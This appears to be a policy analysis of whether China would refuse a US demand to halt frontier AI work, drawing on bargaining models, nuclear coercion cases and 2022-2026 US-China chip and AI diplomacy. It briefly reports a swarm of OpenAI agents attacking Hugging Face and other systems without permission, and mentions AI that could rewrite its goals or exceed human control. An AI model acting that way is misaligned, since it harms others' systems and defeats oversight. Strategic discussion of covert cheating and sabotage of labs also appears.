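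In the long version, rejecting the first offer was worth about $2.13 on average to the responder. Accepting was worth about $1.56, even if the proposer offered the entire dollar, because the responder would then bargain from a weaker position for the rest of the game. The model predicts that responders will reject every first offer in the long version and accept any offer of at least 73 cents in the short version.

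Each group played the whole set of matches twice. The second time, the students rejected 63% of first offers in the long version and 51% in the short one, a suggestive but not conclusive difference (p = 0.08). Among offers of 70 cents or more, the gap was much clearer, with 61% rejected in the long version and 35% in the short one. The first time, the overall rejection rates in the two versions were almost the same, so the students seem to have needed practice to see the danger.

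Because the students were anonymous and knew the odds, reputation cannot explain the difference. This makes the experiment the cleanest evidence that people refuse generous offers to avoid bargaining from weakness later. But the students were less wary than the model predicts, accepting about two in five offers of 70 cents or more in the long version. Power in the game also shifted with time rather than because of what the responder gave up. Governments may also behave differently from students playing for about $20.

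Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, look at promises instead. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatens to harass American forces in the area if it refuses. The researchers randomly varied two details:

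- whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region
- whether China had respected an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more

Respondents thought a stronger China was more likely to carry out its threat, by about 0.45 points on a five-point scale, and were less confident, by about 0.2 points, that it would leave American forces alone if the United States gave in. Overall, they were slightly less willing to resist it. When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, respondents' confidence in its restraint rose by about a third of a point, they found its threat no less believable, and they were about 13% less willing to resist.

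In the refusal rule, greater power raises both the expected penalty *E* and the chance *q* that the leader will exploit a concession. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when everyone already believes the threat, more power may mainly increase the fear of exploitation. A record of restraint lowers that fear without weakening the threat. They also disagree with Sechser about why targets refuse, arguing that a target may reject a demand because it expects the challenger to come back whether or not it concedes, and so sees no reason to give anything up.

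The survey measured what ordinary Americans say about a hypothetical dispute over islands. The effects are small, and Chinese leaders deciding about their country's AI industry may reason differently. But the direction of the effects matches the recurring complaint in the nuclear cases that the United States did not or could not promise to stop.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would also send inspectors to look for secret work, and no state could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. In return, the United States would share its knowledge for peaceful uses.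 It would also stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the system was working.

The order of these steps would have been dangerous for the Soviet Union, which would have opened its territory and abandoned its bomb programme while the United States still had its bombs. If the deal had then broken down, the Americans would have kept the weapons and the engineers who could make more, and the Soviet Union would have lost years of progress. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing bombs within three months, so that the United States would disarm first.

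The commission approved the American approach on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union later vetoed it in the Security Council. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor six days before the commission's vote, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

Of the four cases, this is the most like the present one, because the two states were the leading powers and the lagging one had a serious programme. The power-shift argument predicts the Soviet refusal. But Washington did not threaten to attack or punish the Soviet Union if it refused, so by Sechser's rules this was a proposal, not a compellent threat. Because refusing carried almost no penalty, even a small loss from accepting would explain the refusal. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Stalin would have answered a serious threat.

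Other explanations also fit. Stalin ran a closed and badly damaged country, and foreign inspectors checking its reactors would also have seen how weak it was. He had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and his spies had supplied much of the American design, so he could expect the American monopoly to end soon and had more to lose by stopping. The proposal may also have been too harsh for its rejection to show that no deal was possible. Dean Acheson, the American official whose committee had drafted the original scheme, thought Baruch's insistence that no country could veto punishment for violations would ruin its chances.

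### North Korea from 1993

In 1993 international inspectors demanded access to two North Korean sites that might show how much plutonium the country had secretly produced. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The next year it unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed a deal called the Agreed Framework.

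North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection. In return, the United States promised yearly fuel oil, two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea. Under the deal, North Korea would not have to dismantle its old facilities until the new reactors were nearly finished.

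Haun codes the crisis as a failure of coercion, although both of his explanations predict success. An analyst could also call it a partial success, since the plutonium freeze lasted about eight years. North Korea gave up relatively little bargaining power by accepting the freeze, because it kept its reactor, spent fuel and scientists and could restart if the United States broke its promises. The power reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of pursuing a second route to the bomb through uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

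After that, Washington instead wanted complete and irreversible disarmament, which would have left the regime with only American promises in place of the weapons that protected it. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted its most damaging sanctions. President Trump wanted more, and they left without a deal. In 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible.

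North Korea accepted a limit that it could undo, offered to sell part of its programme, and refused to give up the rest. This suggests that it was protecting its strength more than a reputation for never giving in. But the offers and the likely penalty for refusing also differed. North Korean artillery could do terrible damage to Seoul, which made an American attack unlikely even before the country had a bomb, and trade with China softened the sanctions. North Korea also seems to have worked on enrichment during the freeze, so it may never have intended to give up its route to a bomb.

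### Libya's compliance in 2003

On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and let inspectors verify this. Secret talks with Britain and the United States had begun in March, around the time of the invasion of Iraq. In October the two countries had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Within weeks of the announcement, American aircraft flew the most sensitive nuclear equipment and documents out of the country.

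Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, wanted an end to sanctions and an assurance that the United States would not try to overthrow him. According to the studies that Cebul and colleagues cite, he asked for this assurance repeatedly and received it before dismantling his nuclear programme. The United States lifted its sanctions in stages and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

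Giving up the nuclear program did not weaken Gaddafi much at the time. Libya had bought centrifuges and a warhead design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but it had not enriched a useful amount of uranium and had never assembled much of the equipment. The refusal rule predicts acceptance in this case because the loss was small and the war in Iraq had made the threat vivid.

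Gaddafi had other reasons to accept. Sanctions had hurt the oil industry for years, and Libyan officials had raised the subject of disarmament with Washington in 1999, well before the Iraq war. Writing about Gaddafi's earlier decision to stop supporting terrorism, Haun points to the rise of militant groups inside Libya, which gave Gaddafi a reason to want better relations with the West. An analyst cannot tell from this one success how much the threat contributed to it.

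The later harm came in 2011, when Gaddafi's forces were attacking an uprising and NATO countries bombed them for seven months, until rebels captured and killed him. Cebul and colleagues write that the United States arguably went back on its assurances. It is unclear whether pursuing a bomb would have saved Gaddafi, since Libya might not have managed to build one in eight years. Other governments still blamed the disarmament. In March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry described it as a way of preparing Libya for attack.

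No one had to plan this betrayal in 2003. By 2011, a different American president faced a different crisis, and Gaddafi no longer had any means of making intervention dangerous. The formal models describe this problem with promises between states. A rival deciding whether to halt AI work would have to consider what an American government might want in eight years as well as what the present one says.

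### Iran from 2006 to 2026

The United Nations Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Iran kept refusing as sanctions grew, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

In 2015 Iran accepted a narrower demand from the United States and five other powers. The agreement let it run about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years and keep 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to a level far below what a bomb needs. Iran shipped most of its existing stock abroad and admitted inspectors, and the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. Iran therefore gave up some bargaining power but kept enough of its nuclear program to start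 again if the deal failed.

The deal failed after the United States broke it in May 2018. President Trump withdrew and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. His administration then demanded that Iran end all enrichment, change its missile programme and change its support for armed groups in the region. Posen's warning that yielding to a compellent threat invites further demands fits this sequence fairly well. Iran kept to the limits for another year before exceeding them, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons.

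The two governments negotiated again in 2025. The United States offered relief from sanctions and insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium on its own soil, and Iran refused. On 13 June, two days before the next scheduled round of talks, Israel attacked Iran, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. The United Nations sanctions returned in September. Talks resumed in early 2026. On 28 February, days after a meeting in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire in April stopped most of the fighting but left the dispute over enrichment unresolved.

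Iran accepted limits that it could reverse but refused to give up the capability, even under a credible threat of war, which fits the power-shift argument. Its experience since 2018 also gave it reason to think that compliance would not end the punishment, which lowered the extra penalty for refusing. But refusing did not protect the programme from attack. If Iranian leaders had expected the attacks, the refusal rule might have favoured conceding, because bombing would take away much of the capability anyway. They may have underestimated the threat or believed that they could rebuild.

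National pride explains the refusal about as well. Iranian governments have described enrichment as a right for two decades, and any leader who gave it up would have angered supporters at home. Cebul and colleagues offer another explanation, which doesn't require the concession to shift power. They cite arguments that American pursuit of regime change has made it harder to persuade Iran and North Korea to give up nuclear weapons work. A government has little reason to concede anything if it expects its enemy to seek its overthrow whatever it does.

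All four cases fit the refusal rule, but this is weak confirmation because nobody measured *D* or *q* beforehand, and it is easy to choose values afterwards that produce the known result. Comparing different demands made of the same country is more useful, because the government and the adversary stayed much the same. North Korea accepted a freeze and Iran accepted limits, but each refused to dismantle what it would need to start again.

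### Why the record may mislead about AI

Governments seldom make demands that they expect to fail, so historical success rates are higher than they would be if states issued demands at random. Suppose a government considers 100 modest demands, of which targets would accept 60%, and 100 severe ones, of which they would accept 10%. If it issues 90 of the modest demands and 20 of the severe ones, 56 of the 110 will succeed, or 51%, even though the success rate for severe demands is still 10%.

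Sechser's bargaining model shows a subtler version of this effect. A challenger that believes its target is very determined will ask for less, so demands can succeed more often against determined targets than against weak ones. An analyst who ignored the size of the demands would wrongly conclude that determination makes a state easier to coerce. American officials may have made no public demand to stop frontier AI work because they expect a refusal, though they may simply not want a halt.

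Some selection effects instead lower the measured success rate of demands. Haun argues that great powers sometimes issue a demand hoping the target will refuse and give them a justification for war. Other states give in before anyone threatens them, so those cases are missing from the lists of past demands. For a demand as large as a halt to AI development, the selection effects that raise the measured rate probably matter more, so an analyst should treat the general rate of 35 to 43% as too optimistic a starting point.

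The nuclear cases mislead in other ways, because chips differ from warheads and centrifuges:

- Chips do civilian work. Iran could limit enrichment without closing many businesses, whereas a country that gave up its AI chips would lose services that its companies use every day. The immediate loss *L* is much larger, which makes refusal more likely.
- The first few bombs make an enormous difference to a state's safety, but a few thousand more chips do not. A limit on chips or on AI work can therefore come in thin slices, which a rival may accept more readily.
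- North Korea and Iran were deciding whether to give up the weapon, or the path to the weapon, that might protect them from invasion. China already has nuclear weapons. If they would still protect it after a halt, it has less to lose than those two governments did, and their refusals overstate the chance that it would refuse.
- A frozen bomb programme can restart roughly where it stopped, but a country that halts AI work alone falls further behind.

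The targets also differ. Apart from the Soviet Union, they were small or middling states facing a superpower. Haun's list contains only crises between a great power and a much weaker state, and the target was a minor power in 85% of the pairings on Sechser's list. The Baruch Plan, the one case between leading powers, involved no threat. There is no close precedent for one nuclear-armed great power seriously threatening another to make it give up a major technology.

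## Checking the forecast against China's answers to US pressure

Washington has not told Beijing to stop frontier AI work, but it has cut off chips and threatened sanctions, and the heads of American AI companies have asked the whole industry to slow down. Beijing's recent responses give some idea of how it would react to a harsher demand.

The people who gave those answers have different degrees of authority. Ministry spokespeople state China's official position. State-run newspapers such as China Daily and Global Times print arguments that the government tolerates and often wants foreigners to read, but their editorials don't commit the government to anything. Chinese professors, including those on government committees, give expert opinions, and outside analysts can only interpret what they see. Actions that require some sacrifice from Beijing are better evidence than any statement, because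 a government loses nothing by calling a proposal hegemonic.

### Chips and minerals, 2022 to 2025

In Trump's first term, Washington mostly acted against one company at a time, according to a Fudan University account. For example, it put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that American companies cannot supply without a licence. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted a whole class of products, and Beijing's responses grew stronger over the next three years.

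| Date | What Washington did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips | Filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization |
| 2023 | Extended the limits to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay below them | Barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American memory maker Micron; required licences to export gallium, germanium and graphite |
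| December 2024 | Restricted advanced memory chips and added about 140 companies to the Entity List | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
| April to October 2025 | Blocked Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed it again; extended the Entity List to subsidiaries | Discouraged companies from buying the H20; announced sweeping controls on rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspended the new rare earth controls and the minerals ban for a year |

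Manufacturers need gallium and germanium for some kinds of chips, and rare earths for the magnets in cars and missiles. The truce came about three weeks after China announced its rare earth controls, so Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that counter-pressure works.

China's response to Nvidia's H200 is more informative. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let China buy this chip, which is faster than Huawei's flagship. Almost a year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from Chinese companies that were trying to build their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Turning down better chips to avoid depending on the US suggests that China cares a great deal about its future bargaining power.

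There are other ways to read the small number of orders. Bessent has an interest in showing that chip sales do little for China. Chinese companies could also rent newer Nvidia chips abroad, which made the H200 less attractive. Many governments also protect national champions such as Huawei for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Complaints about copying, April to July 2026

In an April 2026 cable seen by Reuters, the State Department told its diplomats to raise concerns with foreign governments about Chinese companies distilling American models. The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* describes the cable. Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian replied that raising barriers in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide.

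The two governments kept talking. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua.

In July, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that the technology should not be "a solo performance by any single country", as reported in PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. He also opposed overstretching the idea of national security. A day earlier, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China would coordinate development with security and opposed "technological blockade", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*.

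At the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026), Lin praised the organization for giving developing countries more say. He presented wider access to AI as the main goal and did not mention slowing AI development.

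Later that month, American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called this "AI hegemony" and said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, promised "all necessary measures" if the United States harmed China's interests, and asked for more dialogue.

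The ministry conceded nothing, although China could have ended distillation without giving up any chips or laboratories. Ending it could still have set China back considerably, if ChinaTalk is right that the country would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models and methods to learn from. Admitting to the practice would also have made sanctions easier to justify.

### The call to slow down in September 2026

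On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, so that work on safety could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI systems were becoming better at helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other systems without permission. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes his proposal:

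1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same access to its systems as an employee. Anthropic would do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with governments helping where necessary.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones.

Amodei expected the third step to be the hardest, partly because it would be difficult to check whether authoritarian states were complying, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. His essay also called for tighter curbs on Chinese model makers to preserve the American lead, because a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. To a reader in Beijing, the plan meant American companies would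 slow down together while China lost more access to technology and was invited to cooperate later.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This might be worse for China than no slowdown, because American laboratories would keep improving in private while Chinese ones would have fewer new releases to learn from.

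On 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the executives' call and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. Guo Jiakun replied in three sentences, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). He said that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity, that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance and serve nobody's interest.

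Guo did not say whether China would slow down, or whether anyone should. The question had combined two subjects, and his answer fits the second better. News reports went further. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) treated the answer as a rejection, and a report summarised in SEJ's *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026) said Guo had accused the American executives directly, although he named nobody. The answer was probably a rejection, since no Chinese official welcomed the idea, but Beijing left itself room to discuss a slowdown on other terms.

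Editorial writers at the state newspaper China Daily were much blunter. They called the executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared the proposed coordination to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. They also argued that Washington was extending its restrictions to software because curbs on chips and equipment had failed. Global Times, another state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to keep China out of global AI governance, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

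Trump had no interest in slowing down either. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" and that the United States had to beat China. Qi (2026) reported in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge. Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable but also to stay ahead.

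The US and Chinese governments each suspected that a slowdown would benefit the other. Chinese newspapers described it as a scheme to hold China back, while Trump told Huang that AI's critics were playing into the hands of people who might include China.

### Two summits and a new chip rule

Later in September, Xi visited Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement only weakly supports the refusal rule, because every other explanation of Chinese behaviour also predicts that China would accept such a measure.

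On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside the United States or obtaining them through Singapore and several other countries. By ChinaTalk's count, chips rented abroad make up more than a third of China's compute. If the rules work, China will lose access to many of these chips without having agreed to anything.

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and said the rules went against understandings between the two leaders. It promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China was itself attempting compellence, although Sechser would not count this case because China did not threaten military force.

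The new rules might also make China less likely to accept a later demand. In the example of a nuclear-armed rival, the rival lost 0.55 by conceding but would have lost 0.8 under permanent sanctions, so it gave in. If the leader has already imposed a third of those sanctions, the rival would lose only about 0.53 more by refusing, so it refuses. The leader could restore the full threat by offering to lift the existing sanctions in return for compliance, but Washington has kept chip controls out of the AI talks.

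The day after the ministry's warning, Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen. He met him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought Xi saw Trump as his best hope of stopping further controls, because others in the administration were pushing for them (quoted in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change America's decision to compete with China.

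If Garcia Herrero is right, Beijing has a practical reason to doubt any American promise. Trump will leave office in two years, and his departments disagree about chips. The political analyst William Yang expects the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, to push for stricter controls. If Trump promised not to exploit a Chinese halt, that promise would not bind his successor or the Democrats in Congress.

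The two governments described the meeting's outcome differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said Xi had called for joint work on AI risks and human control of the technology, but it did not describe a specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same summit, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules that could stifle AI.

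China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is an early test of its threat to retaliate. The suspension of the ban was due to end in late November, while the wider trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. If Beijing let the ban return, the November rules were probably part of the reason, whereas extending the suspension would suggest that it valued the truce more than punishing Washington. Garcia Herrero warned that renewed controls on rare earths would destroy the truce. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

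### The Hong Kong forum

By the end of November, Chinese critics had more statements from American executives to consider. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. According to The Free Press Journal, one principle was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei and Altman both said their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

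Senior Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong were not persuaded, according to press reports on 3 December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He thought regulators should not curb progress because of any single concern. But he was willing to restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are close to what Amodei most wants to slow.

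Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and markets should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know beforehand when a model will cross their limits.

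The experts also hoped the new dialogue and incident channel would lead to real cooperation, but progress has been slow. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng apparently did not meet about it in Shenzhen, and the status of both arrangements was unclear in December.

Five explanations for China's answers are plausible, and several may be true at once. Most correspond to a term in the refusal rule. Concern for growth raises the immediate loss, *L*. Fear of a lasting loss of power raises *D*, and distrust of the Americans raises *q*, the chance that they will exploit a concession. Equal restraint would reduce *D*. Doubt about the danger has no term because the rule leaves out one benefit of halting, a smaller risk of an AI disaster. A government that doesn't believe in that risk sees no such benefit in giving up its research.

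### Fear of a lasting loss of power

Several Chinese experts and commentators have expressed this fear almost exactly as the theory describes it. In Chen's (2026) *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that governance must not lock in existing advantages. The October Global Times commentary that warned of "unilateral constraints" made a similar point. China Daily's account of restrictions moving from chips to software describes one demand after another, much as Posen would predict.

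Official statements are less specific. The Commerce Ministry's talk of hegemony fits the explanation, but Chinese officials have used that word about American policy for decades and would probably have done so here whatever their reasons. The ministry also boasted that Chinese models came out at about the same time as leading American ones. A government that believed this would not fear being left far behind, though it might resent a freeze just as it was catching up.

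The small number of H200 orders is the strongest evidence for the forecast, because turning down chips reduces the compute China has now. But Chinese companies still publish many of their best models for Americans to use, and Beijing answered the November rules with a warning and a warm welcome rather than immediate retaliation. We would expect neither from a government that thought its survival depended on winning the AI race. The record is better evidence that China worries about depending on the United States than that it fears permanent defeat.

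### Economic growth

Gao stated this explanation most clearly in his remark about development, but he was giving his own opinion. Officials usually mention development and security together, as Lin did in July. In an article published by Mint, Bloomberg's reporters describe AI as a tool Beijing hopes will increase both economic growth and China's global power.

On the weekend when Amodei called for a slowdown, Xi was in New Delhi at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, proposing cooperation on open-source AI and intelligent manufacturing. These plans also aim to spread AI through the economy, so a halt to frontier work might not hurt them much. If growth were its only concern, Beijing might accept a limit on the most advanced systems as long as companies could keep using the rest.

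A desire for growth can't explain China's response to the H200, though. A government interested only in growth would encourage its companies to buy the best chips they could get. Nor can growth alone explain why Chinese commentators dwelt on who was proposing the slowdown. If lost income were their only concern, they would object whoever proposed it.

### Doubt about the danger

Most of the evidence suggests that Chinese leaders don't find the warnings exaggerated. Two exceptions are Guo's complaint about fear-mongering and Gong's insistence that AI is a human-built system, not an uncontrollable natural force.

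On the day Guo spoke, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and stated that whether AI's speed and direction may exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance". That weekend the minister of state security had published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Xi asked for international cooperation on AI governance in July and again in November.

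*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists earlier examples of these concerns, including a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, so it had reason to choose encouraging statements. But the safety framework and the minister's essay were both meant for readers in China, so they would do little to improve the country's image abroad.

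Chinese officials may not fear the same things as Amodei. When they warn of a threat to the regime, they could mean dissidents using chatbots rather than AI systems escaping control. None of these warnings led Beijing to announce limits on the pace of its own laboratories. The evidence shows that Chinese leaders are not indifferent to the danger, but it doesn't show that they consider it great enough to stop AI development.

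### Distrust of the speakers

Chinese commentators attacked the motives of the American executives more often than they disputed the case for slowing down. Some Americans share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a commercial reason to want its competitors to slow down. But he agrees that an uncontrolled race is dangerous.

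The American industry also spent years promoting competition with China. According to Transformer, around Trump's 2025 inauguration Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. A Chinese official who had read these statements would have reason to wonder why the same industry now wanted everyone to slow down.

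If distrust of the executives were the main reason, evidence of their sincerity should soften the response. Altman claimed that OpenAI had slowed at its own expense, yet Gong was still warning about vested interests in December, though Chinese experts cannot check Altman's claim. Distrust of the executives also can't explain why Beijing gave similar answers to the American government, which wanted no slowdown and had its own reasons for restricting chips. Qi's sources at Global Times argued that both American camps want to contain China, which extends the distrust from a few executives to the United States.

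### No offer of equal restraint

Nobody has offered China a halt that would bind both countries equally. Amodei's plan started with companies in democracies, left authoritarian states until last and added curbs on Chinese companies. The US government rejected any slowdown, so the executives could not have promised American restraint even if they had wanted to include China from the start.

China Daily objected partly because the plan left China out. It said a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", and that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. China has accepted several arrangements that apply to both sides, including the AI dialogue and the incident channel. But none of these would slow anyone's research, so they don't show that China would accept a shared halt.

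Some evidence suggests that China would not accept a mutual slowdown. Gao's objection to curbing progress would apply to a mutual slowdown as well as a one-sided one. Beijing could also have proposed a shared limit on frontier AI at its own Shanghai conference or at its three summits with Trump in 2026, but it has not publicly done so. It may have seen no point, since Trump had already said he would refuse.

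## Forecasting what the rival does instead of complying

A government unwilling to meet a demand to halt its AI work can refuse openly and bear the penalty, pretend to comply, build its own supply of whatever the leader withholds, use its own exports as leverage, sabotage the leader's projects, or attack. It can also combine these, as China has by answering American chip controls with protests, limits on mineral exports and support for Huawei. Some combinations would leave the leader worse off than making no demand, so an analyst should forecast them before the leader issues one.

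### Refusing openly or pretending to comply

Open refusal suits a rival that doubts the threat or wants credit at home for resisting it. Its companies can keep hiring, buying chips and publishing research, which a secret programme cannot easily do.

A rival's preparations for the penalty are a better guide to what it will do next than the wording of its refusal. If a government stockpiles components, tells companies to find other suppliers and moves money out of the reach of sanctions before answering the demand, it probably expects to refuse.

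A rival that fears the penalty may only pretend to comply. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force, but from the mid-1920s German pilots trained secretly at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. A state could similarly hide AI work by training models on rented computers in a third country or by describing a forbidden training run as ordinary commercial work. China could also declare fewer chips than it has. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total is so uncertain that a declaration omitting several hundred thousand H100-equivalents would still look plausible.

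A stronger threat can lead to cheating instead of compliance. In the main refusal example, a rival that concedes loses 0.1 immediately and 0.9 in later disputes. If it expects a penalty of 1.2 for refusing openly, it does better to concede. But suppose it can cheat, so that it still loses 0.1 immediately but protects half of its position in later disputes. If the rival sees a 30% chance that inspectors will catch it and the leader will impose the same penalty, its expected loss from cheating is 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.36 = 0.91, which is less than the 1.0 it would lose by complying. Compliance becomes the best choice only if that chance is above 37.5%.

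Cheating is harder when the banned work needs large data centres, like those that train frontier models, because satellites can find them. Research on better training methods needs fewer chips and would be easier to hide. If the rival cheats, a leader whose main worry is safety might end up worse off, because a secret project would probably get less outside scrutiny than a public one.

### Building its own supply and pressing back

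A rival that expects years of pressure has good reason to replace what the leader can withhold, because sanctions are a much smaller penalty if they stop hurting after a few years. China would need two to three years to replace its chips, too long to escape a sudden cut-off, so it would have to refuse the demand first and absorb the damage while it built replacements.

A rival can catch up with fewer resources by copying. In his chapter for the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that if China were content to follow closely behind, it would prioritize espionage against American laboratories and see attacking them as counterproductive, because an attack would destroy the work it hoped to copy. A leader that cut off all copying would remove this reason not to attack.

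A rival can also use chokepoints against the leader by threatening to withhold something the leader needs, which lowers the chance that the leader will carry out its own threat. This is most attractive when the leader has no quick substitute and the rival can afford the lost sales. But the leverage weakens with use. After China disrupted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan developed other sources and cut China's share of its imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. A rival therefore has some reason to threaten more often than it acts, and to save a full embargo for a demand it considers very serious.

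### Sabotaging the leader's projects

Mueller lists many possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and people ranging from researchers to investors. The means of attack range from long-range missiles to hacking, physical sabotage and assassination. The most covert attacks take few resources and are hard to trace, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter them. A low chance of success doesn't deter them much either, because a state may try something that will probably fail if trying takes almost no resources.

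But quiet attacks usually achieve less. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts think the United States and Israel built, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A corrupted training run might similarly set a laboratory back by weeks.

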